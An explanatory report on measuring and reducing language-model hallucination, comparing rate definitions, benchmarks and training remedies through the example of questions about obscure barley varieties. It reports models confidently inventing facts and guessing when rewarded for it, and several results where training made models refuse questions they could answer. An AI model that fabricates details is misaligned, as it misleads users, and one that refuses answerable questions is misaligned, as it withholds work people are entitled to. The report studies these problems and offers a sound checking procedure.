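Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions about who bred particular barley varieties. It names the right breeder 30 times and a wrong one 50 times, and declines to answer the other 20. At least three different figures can summarize this result.

- The error rate is 50 per cent, because 50 of the 100 replies are false.
- The guessing rate is 71 per cent. The assistant failed to give the right breeder for 70 barleys, and for 50 of those it named a wrong one.
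- Accuracy on attempted questions is 37.5 per cent, because it attempted 80 and got 30 right.

A journalist could report 50, 71 or 62.5 per cent as the "hallucination rate" without making an arithmetic error. The choice of figure can change which of two assistants looks better. Here is the same assistant beside a more knowledgeable one that hardly ever declines to answer.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
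|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 30, 50, 20 | 80, 18, 2 |
| Error rate | 50% | 18% |
| Guessing rate | 71% | 90% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 37.5% | 82% |

The second assistant gives far fewer false answers, but it nearly always guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. For questions about obscure barleys, the guessing rate matters most because any assistant will often lack the answer. The other two figures depend heavily on how hard the questions are.

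### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from Wei and colleagues, sorts replies into the same three groups. The first two rows below come from their 2024 paper and the last two from OpenAI's web article on hallucination. The guessing rate is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 61% | 1% | 98% |
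| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 36% | 35% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

For two extra percentage points of accuracy, o4-mini gave nearly three times as many false answers as GPT-5-thinking-mini.

All four models are now old. OpenAI mostly kept questions that its own models had answered incorrectly, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions. This selection may also have raised the rates more for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's.

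### Current models on AA-Omniscience

The best figures for current models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. The firm released 600 of them and kept the rest private.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is a guessing rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, gives the formula as

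$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}.$$

The firm also publishes a net score, which adds one point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores the rest. The deduction is like the one-point penalty in Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

The October figures in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model didn't get right.

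| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | Probably at least 66% | 59% | About 20% or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | 4 to 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | About 2% |

Two of the accuracy figures are estimates. Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, so its accuracy in per cent, A, satisfies A − 0.5(100 − A) = 48, which makes A about 65. Artificial Analysis gives no accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, but reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate. Opus 5.5 reached 66 per cent at a slightly lower effort setting, so Astra's accuracy is probably at least that high.

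Astra's 59 per cent is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it doesn't get right, and it gets about two-thirds of all questions right. Argon answers far fewer questions correctly, but when it lacks the right answer, it almost always declines or gives a partial one.

A model that knows very little can still have a low hallucination rate. A model that declined every question, for example, would score zero. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent.

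Two models can have similar net scores even if one knows more and the other is more cautious. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, a score of 43. Argon got 50 per cent of its answers right and about 7 per cent wrong, while GPT-6 Astra got 63 per cent right and about 20 per cent wrong. Someone who can check answers against a variety register might prefer GPT-6 Astra, but Argon is the better choice for copying answers straight into a seed catalogue.

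### Why one model can have three published rates

Those net scores come from the original version of the test, on which Argon's hallucination rate was 15 per cent. Weeks later, on version 1.1, its rate was 4 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51 to 50 per cent. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed public questions and ones that had become too easy, revised ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones.

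The firm doesn't explain in its articles why Argon's rate fell so much. The corrections may be part of the reason. If a model seldom gives a wrong answer, a few faulty questions can account for a large share of its apparent errors, but they would barely change the error rate of a model that is wrong on a fifth of the test. Whatever the cause, rates from the two versions aren't comparable.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports 4.2 per cent for Carbon on version 1.1, but Artificial Analysis gives 11 per cent in both its announcement and its leaderboard, and that is the figure to use. Voss describes 4.2 per cent as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45 per cent of questions correctly. That description fits Argon, so the article may have mixed up the two models. The figure could also be Carbon's wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is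 between 4 and 5 per cent. The article doesn't give enough information to tell which explanation is right.

Comparisons within one version show large changes over time, though newer models are not always more cautious. At the launch in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort had dropped from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose a little. On version 1.1, the rate then rose from 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

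### Sixty thousand things that don't exist

Someone had to find and check the correct answers to AA-Omniscience's questions, which is difficult for very obscure subjects. Invented subjects avoid this problem because any specific detail about them is false. They also make the error rate equal to the guessing rate, since a model can't get any answers right. Researchers had built tests with invented subjects before, including HalluLens (Bang et al., 2025), but most covered few fields or used a language model to make up the names.

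For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 subjects by recombining parts of real ones. For terms, they joined pieces of existing words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", and then swapped the new words into real terms, changing "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For events, creative works and places, they attached a distinctive phrase to a common pattern, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human", which sounds roughly like a conference. They threw out any invented name that appeared in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

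That left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names. (The paper's text gives 25,890 names, but its table adds up to 25,510, which matches the total.) Nearly half of the entries are medical terms, and none are crop varieties.

The researchers asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, when it dated from and where it came from. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each reply declined to answer, and any reply that didn't counted as a hallucination. The judging was fairly lenient, since a model could break "entermolecule" into its parts and cautiously guess its meaning, and the reply would still count as declining. On a sample of 120 replies, the judge agreed with four human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

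Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate, 7.3 per cent, followed by Qwen 2.5 7B at 9.1 per cent. Mistral 7B reached 33.9 per cent and Gemma 3 12B reached 73.3 per cent. The tenfold gap between models of similar size suggests that training matters a great deal, though this comparison can't show which part of training is responsible.

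### Asking whether something exists, and asking when it began

On a smaller set of 1,200 invented names, those six models had an average rate of 16.2 per cent when asked whether the subject existed and 33.4 per cent when asked what it meant. A question about meaning, date or place implies that the subject exists, and models often answered as if it did.

| Model | Does it exist? | When? | Where? |
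|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 5% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 33% | 36% |

The effect is clearest in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, which almost never claimed that invented things existed but still named a place for four out of five of them.

Not every model shows this effect. Llama 3.1 8B did worse on the existence question than on questions about dates or places, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better on it. So asking first whether a variety exists is a sensible precaution, but it would hardly help with some models.

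Jung and Gonen found that models generally invented more when asked about a term's origin, its uses or its relation to other terms than when asked about dates and places. They suggest that these more open-ended questions leave room for many plausible answers. A request for the history of a barley variety is similarly open-ended, so it may be riskier than a request for its year of release.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

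Bigger models didn't reliably invent details less often. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the rate of invention on questions about the date of a made-up name fell from 32 per cent with 1.7 billion parameters to 10 per cent with 14 billion, then rose to 33 per cent with 32 billion. For Meta's Llama models, it rose from 1 per cent with 8 billion parameters to 16 per cent with 70 billion.

The two open reasoning models in the test, GPT-OSS 20B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, invented details more often than most of the other models, except on the existence question. This agrees with what Kirichenko and colleagues found about reasoning training and abstention. But longer reasoning didn't increase invention. When the researchers raised GPT-OSS's reasoning setting from low to medium, its rate of inventing dates fell from 56 to 38 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because it excludes questions on which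 a model ran out of space before answering, which happened more often at the higher settings.

Extra training in a field also had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical model, invented details about non-existent medical terms 47 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for a general Gemma model of the same size. But BioMistral did worse than the Mistral model it came from, at 76 per cent against 67, and the legal model SaulLM did much worse, at 90 against 64. A model trained on agronomy might therefore be more likely than a general assistant to describe Aldmoor.

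Models can also invent details when they decline to answer. The researchers read 64 such replies and found that 23 made specific claims about something related, and 11 of those 23 included a false or non-existent detail. For example, a model might say that it has no record of Aldmoor and that the user may be thinking of another barley, then give the wrong breeder for that one. PhantomBench counts such a reply as a success, so its rates understate how often users receive false details.

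### Do models treat rare things like invented ones?

Jung and Gonen also asked eight models the same questions about real subjects, to test whether the results for invented subjects apply to rare ones. Rare subjects appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones at least 500 times. A barley variety with one register entry and two trial reports would count as rare.

One study compared how often models declined to answer across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject type. The rates for invented subjects had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare subjects, but only 0.322 with those for common ones. Squared, these correlations mean that the rates for invented subjects shared about 57 per cent of their variation with those for rare subjects and 10 per cent with those for common ones. Models also tended to decline in similar ways for invented and rare subjects, such as by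 saying that they didn't recognise the name.

This is useful evidence because a model's behaviour with made-up names helps predict its behaviour with obscure real ones. But a correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal. It would be a perfect 1 even if every model declined 30 percentage points less often for rare subjects than for invented ones. It also doesn't measure how many of the answers about rare subjects were correct.

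The models with the lowest hallucination rates were also more likely to decline questions about common subjects. Part of Llama 3.1 8B's low rate therefore comes from a general tendency to decline questions, and it would also refuse some questions about well-documented barleys.

A few of the "non-existent" subjects may be real, because Dolma's text stops in 2023. The strongest model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for today's best models, such as Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2.

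Dasu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested models with up to 671 billion parameters on impossible programming requests. For requests that broke a mathematical limit or contained contradictory demands, the hallucination rate fell from 84 per cent in the smallest models to 32 per cent in the largest. For software packages and features that didn't exist, it fell only from 88 to 61 per cent. Reasoning can reveal a contradiction, but it can't show that a plausibly named package or barley variety doesn't exist.

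The models were much more likely to invent details when a fictional name looked ordinary. They caught 86 per cent of misspelled package names, but for correctly spelled fictional ones they invented details 94 per cent of the time. Aldmoor would be harder to catch because it looks like an ordinary name.

### Two hundred bacteria that nobody has found

A test with invented bacteria seems to contradict all this. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a project hosted by the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, Münch, Safaei and colleagues gave 57 models 200 made-up names. There were fifty of each kind: combined English words, such as "Crimson Horizon"; combined Latin words; a real genus with an invented species, such as *Escherichia phantasmus*; and an invented genus with a real species name.

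The leading models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge of these bacteria in at most 0.5 per cent of prompts, while the weakest did so in about 65 per cent.

But the researchers only asked each model to rate how much it knew about the bacterium as "limited", "intermediate" or "extensive", not to give any facts about it. Two of the three versions of the question also let the model say that it had no information. This is much closer to asking whether Aldmoor exists than to asking who bred it. GPT-OSS 20B would probably have done well on such a test, since it rarely said an invented thing was real, but it still made up places for most of the invented things.

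If "limited" counts as a partial hallucination, the range across models becomes roughly 0.5 to 92 per cent. Counting it that way is probably too harsh, because "limited" was the most modest label available in one version of the question.

The results of the bacteria test and PhantomBench are therefore compatible. Leading models seem to be good at reporting that a name is unfamiliar, at least when someone asks directly and offers a short list of replies. They may not use that judgement when the user simply asks for a date. Neither study tested this by getting both a rating and a set of facts from the same models for the same invented names.

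### What the rates imply for a real but obscure barley

The AA-Omniscience rates can give a rough idea of how often models invent a breeder, which the agriculture benchmarks didn't measure. Suppose a user asks a model who bred each of 1,000 obscure barleys, and it gets 200 right. The results below assume that it guesses at the rest as often as it does on the benchmark.

| Model | Wrong breeders | No breeder given | Named breeders that are right | Same measure on AA-Omniscience |
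|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 472 | 328 | 30% | About 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 400 | 400 | 33% | About 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 88 | 712 | 69% | About 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 32 | 768 | 86% | About 96% |

(The table ignores partly right answers, and it gives every model the same 200 barleys, although Astra and Opus would probably know more of them than Argon.)

The model's tendency to guess is the same in the last two columns, and only the difficulty of the questions differs. More than three-quarters of the answers Astra gives on the benchmark are right, compared with fewer than a third on the obscure barleys. A user who has learned to trust an assistant on familiar topics will therefore trust it far too much on rare ones. This is a much bigger problem with a model that guesses half the time than with one that rarely guesses.

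The benchmark rates might not apply to very obscure barley varieties. A model could invent details less often for these if it declines more readily when it doesn't recognise a name, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Michael Batkin. It could invent them more often if the name is familiar but the fact isn't, or if the user asks it to "write the catalogue entry".

Asking for a full profile makes an invention more likely than asking for a single detail. If a model knows none of three details about a barley variety and invents each one independently 59 per cent of the time, 93 per cent of its profiles will contain at least one invention. If it invents each detail 4 per cent of the time, about 12 per cent will. In practice, a model probably tends to invent all three or none, which would bring both figures closer to the single-question rates.

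A model with an overall rate of 59 per cent might name a false breeder every time it is asked about some barley varieties and never for others, so the rate also doesn't show how often it will do so for a particular variety. In the tests of impossible programming requests, the particular request accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model for only 15 per cent. Of the 270 requests, 33 fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. For questions about a single barley, the name of the variety and the wording of the question may therefore matter more than which model is used.

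## Which remedies reduce invention, and what do they show about its causes?

A model that invents a barley's breeder because it never learned the name should do better when given a page that states the name. If the model guesses because training rewarded guessing, changing the reward should reduce the guessing even when the name is still missing. Researchers have tried both remedies, in one case on the same models.

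### Giving the model a page to read

Retrieval means searching the web or another collection and adding the passages found to the prompt. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models with and without retrieved documents on four sets of factual questions. These are the average results before any extra training.

| Model | Documents | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
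| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |

Qwen's results are what one would expect if missing facts were the main problem. Llama also got more answers right, but it gave slightly more wrong ones too, because it declined less often. Wrong answers rose most on questions that require combining several facts, from 64.7 to 73.0 per cent. One possible reason, suggested by Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy, is that documents about a subject make a model readier to answer even if they don't contain the fact requested, though this experiment didn't test that.

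Models do very well when the prompt contains the right passage, as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 did in SeedBench. For an obscure barley, that passage is hard to find, and if nobody has published the variety's parentage, no search can find it. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about unlisted birthdays, and conclude that assistants will still need to decline some questions however good search becomes.

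A search may also return a page about a different crop with the same name, such as a lettuce instead of the barley. This can be worse than finding nothing, because the model can then copy the lettuce's real breeder and year into its answer about the barley.

Even the correct page may answer only part of the question. Suppose a user asks for a full profile of a barley, but its register entry gives only the name, country and maintainer. The model can copy those three details and invent the parent varieties, and a link to the register will make the whole profile look verified.

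### Rewarding a model for declining

TruthRL itself is a training method that changes the reward. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The model writes a group of replies to one question.
2. A checker marks each reply as right, wrong or an admission of uncertainty.
3. Each reply receives a reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{right} \\ 0 & \text{declined} \\ -1 & \text{wrong} \end{cases}$$

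4. The software compares each reward with the group's average, r̄, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Training makes replies that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 0. If a model gives eight replies about who bred a barley variety, and one is right, five are wrong and two decline, the average is −0.5. Declining therefore becomes more likely, though the right answer gets a larger boost. Declining scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

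For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same models with a two-way reward, which gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reward | Right, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
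| Three-way (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

The last two rows differ only in the reward, so comparing them is close to the test that the incentive explanation needed. The two-way reward practically stopped the model from declining to answer. When the model answered from memory, it also gave three times as many wrong answers with the two-way reward as with the three-way reward. *KARL* (2026), a paper on a related method, also found that a right-or-wrong reward drove abstention to zero early in training. These results show that a reward of this kind is enough to cause guessing, but not how much of a commercial assistant's guessing comes from its rewards.

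With the three-way reward, the model's share of right answers was about 6 percentage points lower from memory and 8 points lower with documents than with the two-way version, but it handled questions it couldn't answer much better. On a set so difficult that almost no method got any right, it declined to answer 84.5 per cent of the questions and got the rest wrong, while the model trained with the two-way reward got nearly all of them wrong.

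The same experiment tested whether fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts encourages invention. When the researchers trained Llama only to reproduce correct answers, its wrong answers from memory rose from 53.1 to 75.2 per cent and its right answers fell to 24.8 per cent. With documents in the prompt, wrong answers rose by only about 5 percentage points. These results fit Kang and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

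*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a test on PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' set of questions about rare subjects. In training, the model earned one point for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. It could have earned full marks by declining every question, so the training also penalised large changes from its original behaviour. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent, so about six in ten of its answers were still wrong. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent in relative terms.

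Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" works only if the model already says it sometimes. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), this reward reduced wrong answers on multiple-choice medical questions but failed on open-ended ones, where the models said "I don't know" too rarely for the training to reinforce it. A question about who bred a barley variety is also open-ended.

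### When a model declines too much

An assistant that refused every question about barley would never invent a breeder, but nobody would use it. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for declining to answer and measured the result on one set of questions, which came with documents.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
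| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by about one point. The next increase reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points but right answers by 6.1, so the extra caution mostly suppressed correct answers.

Raising the reward for declining can make a small model stop answering altogether. In the medical test, a Granite model with 2 billion parameters declined almost no questions when the reward was −0.5 and every question when it was 0.3. At 0.3, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters declined 41 per cent of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such collapses and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors.

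A model can also learn to decline questions without learning which ones it should decline. In a method called R-Tuning, researchers collect many replies to each training question, 256 in Wei's version. If none is right, they replace the training answer with "I don't know". After this training, Llama declined to answer 91.3 per cent of the problems in a school mathematics set, though it had solved 83 per cent of them before. The version of Llama trained with TruthRL solved 84.6 per cent.

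One way to limit refusals is to make the reward for declining depend on the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for search agents, models that run their own searches. The base reward for declining is one minus the model's estimated chance of being right. If an agent had found a barley's breeder in 20 per cent of earlier attempts, the base reward would be 0.8, but at 90 per cent it would be 0.1. The reward drops if the agent declines too often overall.

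### Telling a model how sure it must be

A seed company compiling a catalogue can tolerate fewer errors than a curious gardener, so no single level of caution will suit everyone. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold in the prompt, and tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

All four models declined more often as the threshold rose. With a one-point penalty for mistakes, stating a threshold of 50 per cent improved every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

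A simpler remedy in the same study needs no threshold. The model answers twice, judges whether the two answers are consistent, and declines to answer if they aren't. The wrong-answer figures below follow from the published accuracy and penalty scores.

| Model | Right, asked once | Wrong, asked once | Right, asked twice | Wrong, asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
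| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Asking twice removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, which suggests that most of those errors were guesses that changed between attempts. Two-thirds of Claude's errors remained, so asking twice is much less informative for some models than for others. Every model also lost some right answers, so each would have scored lower on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy.

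In smaller models, abstention may depend on the prompt's wording and not on the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75 per cent, they declined 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

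One explanation is that the models had no usable estimate of their own accuracy. Moon tested this by stating in the prompt how likely the model's answer was to be right, so that it only had to compare that figure with the threshold. The models still almost ignored the threshold, averaging 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it). Moon also trained one model to follow two thresholds. At a threshold of 75 per cent, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 1 per cent of questions, but this rose to more than 93 per cent when the prompt began with "Keep your reply to a few words."

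Larger models can be sensitive to wording too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt that worked for other models had much less effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B. It declined fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent, and only about a third above that. Of the 20 paraphrases the researchers tried, 13 made it decline more than 80 per cent of questions at a threshold of 100 per cent.

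In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found out why earlier training had failed to teach thresholds. That training used Kalai and colleagues' penalties for mistakes, which are 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 points at 90 per cent. The usual training method then divides by the standard deviation, as in TruthRL's fourth step. If half the replies in a group are wrong and half decline, a mistake gets −1 and declining gets +1 at either threshold, so the training signal is the same despite the different penalties.

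He and colleagues removed that division. To stop the huge penalties at high thresholds from dominating training, they also gradually shrank the rewards towards the milder rule used in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). At a threshold of 85 per cent, that rule gives 0.15 for a right answer and takes away 0.85 for a mistake. As the threshold rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions that a model with 4 billion parameters declined rose from 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68 to 81 per cent.

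Most of that success came from mathematics and science. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of obscure factual questions, even the larger, 30-billion-parameter model fell short of the requested accuracy by 37 points on average, about the same as a model trained only for correctness. It declined more often, but its remaining answers were hardly more accurate. He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts. Missing facts can't be the whole explanation, because a model that could detect which facts it lacked could have declined those questions. Training made the model decline more often without teaching it to distinguish the obscure facts it had learned from those it hadn't.

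### Detecting an invented name from inside the model

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. A detector like this doesn't need the model to express uncertainty.

To get labelled examples, they had several open models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the specific details, searched the web for each one, and marked each as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. They counted the last two groups as hallucinations. In a sample of 50, a person who checked the same details agreed with Claude 84 per cent of the time. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude caught 81 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged details.

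The simplest probe computes, for each token,

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b).$$

Here **h**<sub>i</sub> is the list of numbers representing token i in one of the model's last layers. The list of weights **w** and the constant b are learned from the labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A name or date gets the highest score among its tokens, since in "born in 2002" only the final digits may be wrong. A second version of the probe also makes small trainable changes to the model's layers.

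The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B (0.5 is chance).

| Test | Next-token uncertainty | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adjusted layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The probes did best in every row, and their lead was widest on long answers, which are most like a barley profile. This adds to the evidence that a model's internal activity contains warning signs that don't appear in its answers.

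What the probes detect is less clear. A probe attached to one model worked nearly as well on text written by another, and its score usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The score should have fallen more if the probe depended on what its own model had learned. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly pick up signs common to all the models, which might include the kind of detail that tends to be false. The labels could make this worse for rare subjects. If a barley's true parents appear only in an unscanned trial report, a web search can't confirm them, and the true answer gets the same label as an invention. A probe trained on such labels may flag every obscure parentage as invented.

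Finding an error is also easier than correcting it. To test whether common words were displacing the right answer, Ruscio and Thompson removed the part of a model's activity linked to word frequency. This changed which word the model ranked first but rarely recovered the right answer.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A probe can stop an answer as soon as one token looks suspicious. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, where Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80 per cent of questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Stopping suspicious answers raised the accuracy of the answers that remained, but reducing false answers by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct ones. They call this trade-off impractical.

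An assistant could instead show the answer and highlight the doubtful details. For an obscure barley, it might leave "spring malting barley" unmarked and highlight the release year and both parent varieties. Unlike a refusal, this would give the user the parts that are probably right and show which details to check.

Highlighting will miss some inventions, though. On long factual answers, the better probe caught 72 per cent of invented details when set to wrongly flag 10 per cent of true ones. In a set of barley profiles with 60 true details and 40 invented ones, the probe would then flag about 29 of the inventions and 6 of the true details. About 11 of the 65 unmarked details would still be false, which is 17 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of the whole set. But readers may trust an unmarked detail more than they would without any highlighting.

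Another option is to have the model reason more about doubtful answers. Arana and colleagues asked models to reason step by step only when five sampled answers to a question disagreed. This was about as accurate as reasoning through every question and used fewer tokens. Their tests didn't cover obscure facts, but reasoning might also help a model recall a breeder's name that it has stored but failed to retrieve.

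### Checking a claim about a variety

Someone with an assistant's answer about a variety can check it in three steps.

1. **Ask whether the variety exists.** Start a new conversation with web search off, and name the crop, as in "Is there a barley called Aldmoor?" Treat a "no" or an expression of doubt as a warning. A "yes" proves little, since some models say that invented things are real.
2. **Ask again afresh.** Put one precise question, such as the year the variety joined a particular national list, in several new conversations. If the answers conflict, discard them all until a document settles the matter. If they match, the detail still needs checking.
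3. **Consult a register or genebank record.** Use an official variety register for a bred variety and a genebank's catalogue for a landrace. Match the crop as well as the name, try known synonyms, and note whether the year refers to an application, a listing or a sale. If the assistant gave a link, open it and find the claim on the page. Many registers don't list parents, so a parentage may need a trial report or the breeder's own description. If no document gives one, leave it blank.
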